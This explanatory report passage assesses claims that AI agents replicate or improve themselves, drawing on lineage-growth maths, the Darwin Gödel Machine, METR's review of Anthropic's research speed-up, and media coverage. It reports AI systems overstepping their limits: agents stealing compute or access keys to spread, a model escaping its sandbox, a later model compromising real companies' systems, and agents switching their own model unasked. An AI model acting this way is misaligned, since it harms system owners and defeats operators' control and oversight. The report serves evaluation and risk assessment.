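- All surplus goes into copies. Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers, by contrast, start a child only if they will still have at least 81 days' rent afterwards.
- No savings disappear when an agent fails. An agent netting $3 a day needs 17 days to save $50, and many will fail first. If their savings are lost, the expected number of offspring falls from 1.2 to about 0.7, and the agent would need nearly $4 a day for the line to grow.
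- Each copy earns as much as its parent from the first day. In practice, copies with the same skills would probably compete for the same customers.
- Agents fail independently. A model company that closed all their accounts would break this assumption in an afternoon.

A young line of agents can die out by chance even if its agents average more than one offspring each. In simulations reported in *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), only 21% of lines with an average of 1.1 offspring took off, and none did at 0.9. A hobbyist whose only line dies out therefore hasn't shown that the design is harmless.

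For Sami and the automaton in the 14-day run, $r$ was negative, so their lines couldn't have grown no matter how cheap a copy was. Spore.fun shows that an average above one child per agent may not last. Its founder had two children, which had an average of three each. The next generation averaged 0.67 and the one after that 0.25, a decline Hu and Rong link to "external pressures".

#### If the agent steals its computers

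An agent that steals computing power doesn't need customers, because it pays no rent and a copy costs it almost nothing. Its expected number of offspring is the number of successful thefts per day divided by the daily chance of removal. If it attempts one theft a day with a 6% chance of success and has a 5% daily chance of removal, the result is 1.2, the same as for the agent netting $3 a day. The 6% is roughly the success rate of Palisade's copies of copies against easy targets. Owners have a strong reason to remove a thief, though, and a 10% daily chance of removal would halve the result to 0.6.

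An agent can replicate without moving its weights. Crawley and Tanaka point out that it could steal someone's access keys to a hosted model and use them to run more agents. They also give a worked example in which agents that steal keys cooperate. A laboratory tests 16 agents together and finds a 10% chance of success, half of what growth requires. If that chance rises slightly with group size, a group of more than about 463 would grow, even though no individual agent had become more capable.

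Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. They also assume that a large group is no easier to catch than a small one, which seems doubtful. But they identify a real difference between honest copies, which compete for customers and so earn less as they multiply, and thieves, which can share what they discover. A test that finds a few agents safe may therefore be poor evidence about thousands.

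### Can a model have offspring that evolve?

Projects such as Spore.fun promise evolution as well as copying. Evolution requires copies that differ in ways their own offspring inherit. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five ways a model could reproduce.

| Method | What the child inherits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | Works, but identical copies can't evolve |
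| Write out a program that trains a child | The program's text, with occasional errors | Tiny models reproduced and improved |
| Copy the weights with random changes | The altered weights | Populations died out, stopped changing or improved slightly and stalled |
| Teach a new model | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | The program survived almost intact, but much of the knowledge didn't |
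| Copy the weights, then train the copy further | The weights and a changing set of training texts | Not tested |

The tiny models had at most about 1.2 million parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first program, which trained a small model to recite the program's own text. Hintze's software then ran the recited text to produce the next model. Three generations of 20 offspring each contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, and every error in the other offspring was fatal. A second experiment began with a deliberately poor copier in a population of 100. After 16 generations of selection, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Another line learned to play a simple block-catching game perfectly in 107 steps.

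These models pass the fourth check because their offspring had offspring. But they reproduced in a sandbox on Hintze's computers, and Hintze's software ran every stage, so they don't pass the checks on ownership and removal.

Hintze finds that teaching a child model is currently infeasible for large models. A large model can't output everything it has learned, so the child has to learn from samples of the parent's output. Training on those samples takes a lot of computation and loses rarer knowledge. Hintze tried it with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models. After two or three days of training on a single GPU, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Making 100 better-trained children would take about four and a half years on one consumer GPU, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

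Qwen3-0.6B also couldn't write the necessary program and needed special training to recite it. The smallest model that wrote a working one had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many. So far, the models that can design their own reproduction are too expensive to train in this way. This is reassuring about the risk of large models evolving, but they could still spread, because copying a weight file requires no training.

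### Which demonstrations to report

Two common demonstrations fail all of the later checks. In one, an agent starts a second process on the computer it runs on, and that process ends when someone switches the computer off. In the other, an agent deploys a template to its operator's cloud account, and the copy is lost when the operator closes the account.

| Demonstration | Later checks passed | Sensible response |
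|---|---|---|
| A second process on the same computer | None | No report |
| A template deployed to the operator's cloud account | None | No report |
| Weights copied to a server that the operator rented | None | No urgent report, since models did this in 2025 |
| A child on a server that the parent paid for | Part of the ownership check | Ask for the removal test |
| A child that outlasts its starting money after the parent and operator have gone | Ownership and removal | Tell an evaluator before publishing the code |
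| Grandchildren under those conditions | All | Report urgently |
| A copy on a machine or account whose owner didn't agree | Possibly none | Report urgently, and tell the owner |

An unauthorised copy is urgent even if it is clumsy and soon crashes, because the agent has crossed a boundary that its operator may have thought secure. A copy that resists removal or restarts after being stopped is equally urgent. Before trying to reproduce the result or posting about it, the operator should stop every instance they can find, cancel the agent's keys, keep the logs and contact an evaluator such as METR or the AI Security Institute. There is time for a second opinion if an agent must save for 17 days to buy a copy, but Palisade's agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes for each replication.

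## Checking a claim that an agent improves itself

Self-improvement is harder to check than replication because it requires comparing two versions of an agent. The second version may look better because it had easier tasks, a newer model, more computing time or better luck. People also use "self-improvement" to mean at least five different things, so an announcement may not be about the kind its readers imagine.

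### Five kinds of change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, counts an agent as self-improving when it turns experience into lasting changes to its model or harness and becomes more capable as a result. This definition covers anything from a line in a notebook to a newly trained model.

| What the agent changes | Example | Can the gains compound? | What limits them |
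|---|---|---|---|
| Its notes | It records that a website rejects large files | A little | The model has to find the right note and use it |
| Its prompts or skills | It saves a procedure that worked | A little | What the model can do with good instructions |
| Its harness | It writes itself a better search tool | Yes, for a while | The same model still does the reasoning |
| Its choice of model | It switches to a newer release | No | The next jump has to wait for someone else's next model |
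| Its weights | It trains itself or a successor | Yes | Computing power, data and the supply of good ideas |

In the first three, the agent does its own elicitation. They draw out ability the model already had, as the notes passed between copies did in Anthropic's trial, and they stop helping when little is left to draw out. Automaton's code editing is the third kind. Only new weights can raise the limit on what the model can do, and only if the new model is good enough to do the next round of work.

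Gains compound when each one makes the next easier to get. Suppose the first round of changes adds $g$ points to an agent's score and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before. If $r$ is below one, the total can never exceed

$$\frac{g}{1-r}$$

so an agent that gains 10 points at first and half as much each time after that will never gain more than 20. If $r$ is one or more, the gains continue until something else stops them. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the first round, so an assessor should ask for the gain and the cost of every round.

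### A fair before-and-after test

Someone outside the project should choose a fixed set of tasks before the agent starts changing itself, and keep them where the agent can't read them. The old and new versions then each attempt those tasks several times, with the same model and the same budget. If the claim is that the agent trained a better model, only the model should differ.

The test also needs a control agent that isn't allowed to edit itself but gets as much computing power as the self-improver used, including what it used to change itself. The control could use the extra power to make more attempts at each task. An agent that solves 20% of tasks on one try, and can always recognise a correct answer, would solve 49% with three independent tries. Real attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still come from the extra tries rather than self-improvement.

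Small tests are also very noisy. Suppose an agent solves 24 of 50 tasks before editing itself and 29 afterwards, a rise from 48% to 58%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary through luck, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{50} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{50}} \approx 0.099$$

or about ten points. The rise is one standard error, and two equally good agents would differ by that much or more nearly a third of the time. With 200 tasks, the same rise would be two standard errors, which is decent evidence.

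An assessor can learn more by comparing the results task by task. If the new version solved five extra tasks and lost none, all five changes were improvements, which would happen by luck once in 32 tries. If it gained 15 and lost 10, the net gain would still be five, but the evidence would be much weaker, because a split at least that favourable would happen by luck about 21% of the time.

Picking a winner causes a larger error. Suppose an agent writes 20 variants of itself, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests them on 50 tasks. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, and the best of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate:

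$$1.87 \times 7.1 \approx 13 \text{ points}$$

The agent keeps the highest-scoring version and reports 63%, but on fresh tasks that version would score about 50% again. Programs that improve themselves by trial and error select versions this way in every round, so the assessor needs a second set of tasks and should use it only once, at the end.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case of an agent editing its own harness. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical, so the newer system tests each change instead.

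The program started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, it picked an earlier version of the agent, favouring those with high scores and few versions already made from them. OpenAI's o1 model read the record of a task that this version had failed and proposed one improvement, which the agent then wrote into its own code. The program tested the new version and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. Only about half of the new versions met that condition. After 80 rounds, the best agents had more precise editing tools and made several attempts at a task before choosing one, but the models' weights had never changed.

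| Test and model | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, the 50 search tasks, o3-mini | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
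| Polyglot, full benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

SWE-bench contains real repair jobs from Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. On Polyglot, the evolved agent gained 24 points on the tasks used in the search but 16.5 on the full benchmark. The original agent scored almost the same on both, so the search tasks weren't simply easier. Nearly a third of the 24-point gain was probably luck or a fit to those particular tasks, but the score on the full benchmark still more than doubled.

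The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen. This is useful evidence, partly because o1 had been shown the hidden tests for the tasks it was diagnosing and could have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the changes. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, raising the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

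The SWE-bench improvements helped both of the other models tested, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained even more than the model used in the search. But the Polyglot improvements added only about one point when either Claude model replaced o3-mini. The paper presents this as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, which seems wrong because a gain that small could easily be chance. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original agent raised its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of self-editing had achieved.

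#### Did the improvements compound?

The researchers ran a control in which the original agent wrote all the changes, so the agents being changed could improve but the agent changing them couldn't. The control reached 39% on SWE-bench. This means 19 points of the 30-point gain came without any improvement in the agent writing the changes, and the other 11 are the evidence for compounding.

The full system cost about $22,000 to run and the control about $10,000. With another $12,000, the control might have closed some of the 11-point gap, though Zhang and colleagues report that its gains tapered off quickly. The best evolved agents also cost more per task than the original. The researchers repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with fairly consistent results, but the more expensive SWE-bench comparison would benefit from repeats too.

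On the scale used for Automaton, the system's improvement is "unassisted", because no person chose or repaired the individual edits. It could count as "recurring" only after an outside group got the same result. People wrote the procedure that selected and tested the agents, and the system couldn't change it. Later systems have tried to loosen that restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites one called Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. Another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. This makes sense if the aim is compounding improvement, since the version with the best score today may not be the best at producing better versions.

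### Agents that train models

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small project called autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. Karpathy reported that over about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

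With 700 tries, some changes were bound to look good by luck, so Karpathy tested them on a larger model than the search had used. The gains held. This test is a much better check than the original scores, and anyone with a suitable GPU can repeat it because the code is public.

The agent in Autoresearch didn't improve itself. A leading commercial model did the research, and it improved a different, far weaker model. For this to be self-improvement, the new model would have to take over the research, which a model at GPT-2's level couldn't begin to do. Autoresearch is a good small demonstration of AI speeding up AI research, but people who call it self-improving are skipping that step.

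SPADE, an open-source project from several universities, comes closer to self-improvement because the model that does the work is also the one that changes. In *Import AI 470*, Clark describes how one model writes practice tasks as small programs and learns to solve them. It gets a reward for writing tasks that it solves much better with a hint than without one, which favours tasks that are difficult but within reach. Training on these tasks changes the model's weights.

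The largest version, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 58.3 on a set of benchmarks, 8.1 points higher than before training. It also scored 5.3 points higher than the best comparison model, which had trained on a fixed set of tasks. Ordinary training would therefore have produced about 2.8 of the 8.1 points, and the remaining 5.3 came from letting the model write its own exercises.

This is probably the strongest recent open-source example of a model improving its own weights, but there's little reason to expect runaway improvement. As Clark notes, the method can't take a model far beyond what the original model could come up with, because that model has to generate the exercises. People also built the training procedure and decided when to use it.

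### Agents that switch their own model

*Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, September 2026) reported that Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had found agents changing their own underlying model without a person telling them to. The report used the term "agentic self-modification". The finding is unusual because it concerns propensity, or what agents tend to do without instruction, while most experiments in the field tell the agent what to do.

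An agent that can edit its own files can often switch to a different model by changing one line in a settings file. The new model isn't necessarily better, as when Automaton was forced to switch to a cheaper one. To judge how worrying a case is, an assessor would want to know what goal the agent had, whether its permissions covered the settings file, and how often it switched models across all runs.

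Even a harmless switch to a stronger model halfway through a trial can spoil the evidence, because the agent's score may jump for reasons unrelated to its edits. Earlier safety tests may also no longer apply, since a harness that was safe with one model may not be safe with another. The operator should therefore record which model answers each request and check this record against the supplier's bill.

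### What Anthropic claimed in June 2026

Laboratories make a larger version of the claim. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a statement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people driving each step. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they said this had not yet happened but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They supported a pause in development only if several leading laboratories, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions.

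Anthropic's evidence was mostly about programming. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and each engineer was merging about eight times as much code as before 2025. *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the second figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

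Tom's Hardware reports two more results. Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. On an internal test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3x and Mythos Preview about 52x. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, and nobody had audited them. The company had filed to go public the week before, so investors were among the readers.

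In terms of the before-and-after test, these are comparisons of successive models that people and AI built together. They are good evidence that Claude had become far more useful for AI research, but they don't show how much faster the research was going. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate this from the eightfold rise in code. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried showed that a researcher's effective output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree.

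Asking people directly doesn't settle the question either. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference may arise because people do some of the faster work on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

### METR's assessment

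METR staff then worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, to examine the claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

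METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

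Progress was already fast during the comparison period. Epoch AI, which created the original index, found that the industry's best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Much of the newer acceleration is in models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

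#### How much of it was AI?

A laboratory can't easily run the control that the before-and-after test requires. Anthropic, for example, would need a copy of itself with the same computers and staff but no Claude. Computing power, hiring and new ideas from people can all speed up progress, so METR had to estimate AI's share. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would account for 80% of that increase, which would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one.

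Doubling the rate of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out a rough calculation. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument goes as follows:

- Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
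- Finding better methods takes both labour and computer time for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computer time hasn't sped up, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure after several months may be nearer ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well. But the answer depends heavily on the second step. If experiments matter more than labour, the required increase in labour is even larger. If the acceleration at the start is smaller, the required increase is much smaller. The same calculation with METR's lower figure of 1.3 would imply a much smaller change in how researchers work.

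Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes another METR study that found no measurable acceleration in progress on seven public optimisation problems, including training small models quickly. AI had contributed to a couple of them. This result is compatible with the speed-up at Anthropic, which has stronger models and far more computing power than the people working on public problems. Together, the two results suggest that the speed-up inside one laboratory doesn't yet apply to AI research everywhere.

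#### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

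Readers can therefore partly check the benchmark analysis, but they have to trust METR on why AI deserves most of the credit, because the published version leaves those reasons out, as Cotra notes. Mowshowitz says it also leaves out the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would be very useful for judging whether the gains will compound.

METR's record gives some grounds for trust. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said that the report's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR rejected the argument even though it agreed with the conclusion, so it is probably not just repeating what the company wants to hear.

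The next risk report shows why someone needed to see the private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

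Anthropic's self-improvement is "assisted" on the scale used for Automaton, because the company's engineers still direct and review Claude's work. It ranks below the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, though its effects are far larger, because the scale measures only how independent the improvement is.

Outsiders can also inspect the smaller projects much more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues published their code, and a sceptic with about $44,000 could rerun the SWE-bench experiment and add a control with the same budget. Autoresearch costs far less to repeat. No outsider could rerun Anthropic's year of research, even with every document. METR's arrangement is the next best option, and small projects that keep some information private could copy it. Sigil Wen, for example, could let an independent evaluator read the accounts of every automaton and publish the totals.

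## How hype and dismissal affect risk perception and policy

Most people will never read METR's assessment of Anthropic or an automaton's accounts. They read in a headline that an AI can copy or improve itself, and a few days later they may read in another that the claim was nonsense. This could be harmless, but it could also lead people to ignore a true warning or push governments into regulating the wrong thing.

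### The AutoGPT craze of 2023

The developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. The program kept prompting a language model by itself, which was new to people who had only used chatbots. Within about a week, an anonymous person had set up ChaosGPT and posted a 25-minute video of it running. According to Futurism, ChaosGPT's goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality.

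ChaosGPT could browse the web and read and write files. It searched Google a few times for destructive weapons, settled on the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and looked for supporters on Twitter. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to Destroy Humanity* concluded that it couldn't do much more than use Google and tweet. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT was a modified AutoGPT that called GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could have ended the attempt by cancelling one API key.

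The story spread within days. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) appeared on 12 April. Three days later, Kahn (2023) covered a similar program in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Ridicule came just as quickly, with Futurism pointing out that human society still seemed to be intact. The alarm and the jokes arrived in the same fortnight, whereas people often describe hype as belief followed by disappointment.

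The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* took a position between hype and dismissal. It said these agents struggled to plan ahead and repeated their own mistakes, but still called them a step towards dangerous AI because they reduced human oversight. Interest faded over the following months, though nobody appears to have published a careful measurement of how fast.

On 16 May 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that OpenAI's plugins had quickly led others to build AutoGPT. He warned that a program that could access the internet and write code could have serious security consequences. At the same hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested testing whether models could replicate themselves and escape. OpenAI had published the results of such a test on GPT-4 about two weeks before AutoGPT existed,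 so the idea didn't come from AutoGPT.

Three years later, agents were far better. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a person "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR can measure. On CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

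People who dismissed agents as a joke in April 2023 were right about ChaosGPT but badly underestimated how much agents would improve over the next three years. People who expected AutoGPT to run businesses by itself were also wrong, and even in 2026 the agents with public accounts could hardly find a customer. The newsletter's view has held up best, probably because it separated what the program could do from where the technology was going.

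### How one careful sentence became a headline

The coverage of Anthropic's October 2026 post on small models and household gadgets is easier to study because the original wording is public. Zhou and Freeman opened with the heavily qualified claim that small models "may be months away from being capable enough" to replicate on such devices. A replicator might spread slowly, doubling over days. The successes came in "simplified evaluations", and the timeline held only if small models kept improving at their past rate.

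| Where | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The post's first sentence | "may be months away from being capable enough" | |
| The post's title | "may be capable of self-replicating" | The months have gone |
| The post's summary for search engines | "may be only months away" | The word "only" |
| Reuters, in an Indian newspaper | "May Soon Self-Replicate" | Little, and the summary keeps the main limit |
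| Fortune | "could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices" | "Capable" has gone from the headline, but the story explains the gap |
| ABC News | "could soon copy themselves in small devices" | The story leaves out the simplified tests |
| Euronews | "will soon self-replicate" | "May" has become "will" |

The claim became stronger before any journalist reported it. Anthropic's title and search summary, which people see when a link is shared, omit some of the caution in the text's first sentence.

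Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI will soon self-replicate and spread beyond data centres* (2026) made the largest change. Its summary kept "may be" but said the models would be difficult to stop "should they decide to carry out cyberattacks". This wording suggests that models might choose to attack, whereas the finding was about what a model could do when researchers told it to spread.

The change in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) is harder to spot. The story says small models might be able to replicate by the end of the year. The post says small models might by then match what GLM-5.2 did in the simplified test, and that working replicators might become possible some time later. ABC did report that replication would probably be slow, and marked the story as still developing.

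Nolan, writing in Fortune, also used "soon" in the headline, but told readers that today's small models can't complete the process and gave several paragraphs to Gregory Kurtzer's criticism. Lack of space is a weak excuse for omitting the limits. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, gave the most important one in a single summary sentence, which said that the tests were simplified and had some security steps removed.

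The criticism then lost details in the same way. In *Anthropic’s Self-Replicating AI Warning*, Bordoloi (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "sounded the AI doomsday bugle again" and scoffed at the idea that a program of several gigabytes could fit inside the chip in a television box. Zhou and Freeman had split the model across 15 boxes because it was too big for one. A reader would come away with a real reason for doubt, that the warning goes well beyond the experiments, and a false one, based on a claim Zhou and Freeman hadn't made.

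Bordoloi also mentions the Morris worm of 1988 as a worm that needed no intelligence. Robert Morris, a graduate student, said he wanted to see how many computers it could reach, and it copied itself onto about 6,000 of the 60,000 then on the internet. It was the first worm to disrupt the internet, and it was an experiment by one person who didn't intend any damage. That is more or less what people worry about with hobby agents, so the example also supports their concern.

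Other outlets covered the dispute as much as the research. A week after the post, クラウド Watch's *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026) put the accusation of stoking fear in its headline and noted that the same doubts arise with every warning. By the end of the month, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) presented the threat as less novel than it seems. The Dispute Index records a milder response from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, who called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

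### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

The accusation is older than the October post. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that such talk attracts investment and distracts people from the harm AI already does. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea a story the industry has imposed on everyone else.

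AI companies have a commercial motive to stress the dangers of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a discussion among TechCrunch editors about what that might mean. Kirsten Korosec suggested that investors might value a company more highly for having a dangerous model, since danger implies ability. But Korosec didn't think the warnings were necessarily planned as marketing, and accepted that many of the people making them were worried. Sean O'Kane doubted that the recent incidents were publicity, because they made the companies look as if they didn't fully understand their own models. Anthony Ha noted that Jacob Coxon had just given up a job at Anthropic over the risks.

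A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Sigil Wen's stake in Automaton, for example, doesn't show that no automaton ever made money. Only some AI warnings can be checked. Ha complained, fairly, that one Anthropic manager's estimate of a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years had no verifiable basis. But anyone with the right hardware can rerun Palisade's experiments, whatever Palisade hopes to gain from them.

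Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compares Coxon's warning to failed forecasts of mass starvation and exhausted oil reserves. A long record of failed predictions is a decent reason to start with a low probability for any new one. But the editorial chose its examples after the outcomes were known, and it leaves out warnings that were right and warnings that did not come true because people acted on them. A record of failed predictions also has no bearing on a claim that somebody has already tested.

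Later events can undermine sceptics' claims as well as enthusiasts'. In spring 2026, Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* described Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview escaping its sandbox as "a masterful display of AI fearmongering-as-hype". By the end of July, Anthropic had admitted that a later model, Mythos 5, had compromised real companies' systems during testing. The admission makes Landymore's dismissal look premature, though it doesn't prove that the earlier account was accurate.

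The same article is more useful where it quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who is sceptical of the Palisade study without leaving out the facts. O'Reilly called the test environments "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for every new victim would be very noisy, but also said that this was probably the first time a model had copied itself by exploiting weaknesses. Elsewhere the article suggests that GPT-5.4 might have copied itself, but GPT-5.4 had installed a different model.

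### What researchers know about warnings

Social scientists have studied how people react to risks and warnings for decades, mostly in connection with storms, pollution and nuclear power.

Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) proposed in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that the public response to a hazard depends on how information about it changes as people pass it on. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends each repeat some parts of a message and drop or strengthen others, so public concern can be far out of proportion to the physical harm, in either direction. That reaction has further consequences, such as lawsuits, regulation and lost trade. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island is a standard example because no deaths were clearly attributed to it, yet it changed the entire nuclear power industry.

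The October headlines fit this framework very well, including its point that parts of a message get dropped. But almost anything fits it, because it allows for concern to rise or fall and gives no way to tell in advance which will happen. It is useful for deciding where to look for changes in a message, but poor for predicting what people will believe next year.

Anthony Downs made a more definite proposal in 1972, in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Downs argued that many public problems go through five stages:

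- Experts are worried, but hardly anyone else is.
- The public discovers the problem with alarm, and is optimistic about solving it.
- People realise how much a solution would cost.
- Interest declines.
- The problem gets only occasional attention, though institutions created at the peak may carry on working.

The public reaction to AutoGPT went from alarm to declining interest but seems to have skipped the stage in between. People lost interest because the program didn't work very well, not because they had realized what controlling it would require. Worry about AI in general hasn't followed the cycle so far either. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Alarm about one program can evidently rise and fade within a much longer cycle of concern about AI.

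#### Does crying wolf matter?

The usual fear about hype is that people who have heard several false alarms will ignore a real one. The evidence is mixed.

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes laboratory experiments in which volunteers expected an electric shock that the experimenter then cancelled. The volunteers showed less fear the next time. But people outside a laboratory don't always act on their fear. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) reports a survey of people on the South Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuation orders and then come ashore elsewhere. The first false alarm had little effect on whether people left for the second storm.

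*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected. The effect can therefore be deadly, but it is far too small to make warnings useless. People still take shelter even though most American tornado warnings are false alarms.

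It isn't obvious which of these cases AI resembles. A hurricane that misses is still visible on the map, so residents can see why officials were worried. A tornado warning comes from one weather service, whose record people can judge. Warnings about self-replicating AI come from hobbyists, companies, charities and government institutes, and nobody seems to have tested whether the public distinguishes between them. If it does, a failed boast about Automaton won't harm the AI Security Institute, but if people remember only that "they said AI was copying itself and it wasn't", every exaggeration will lose the institute some trust.

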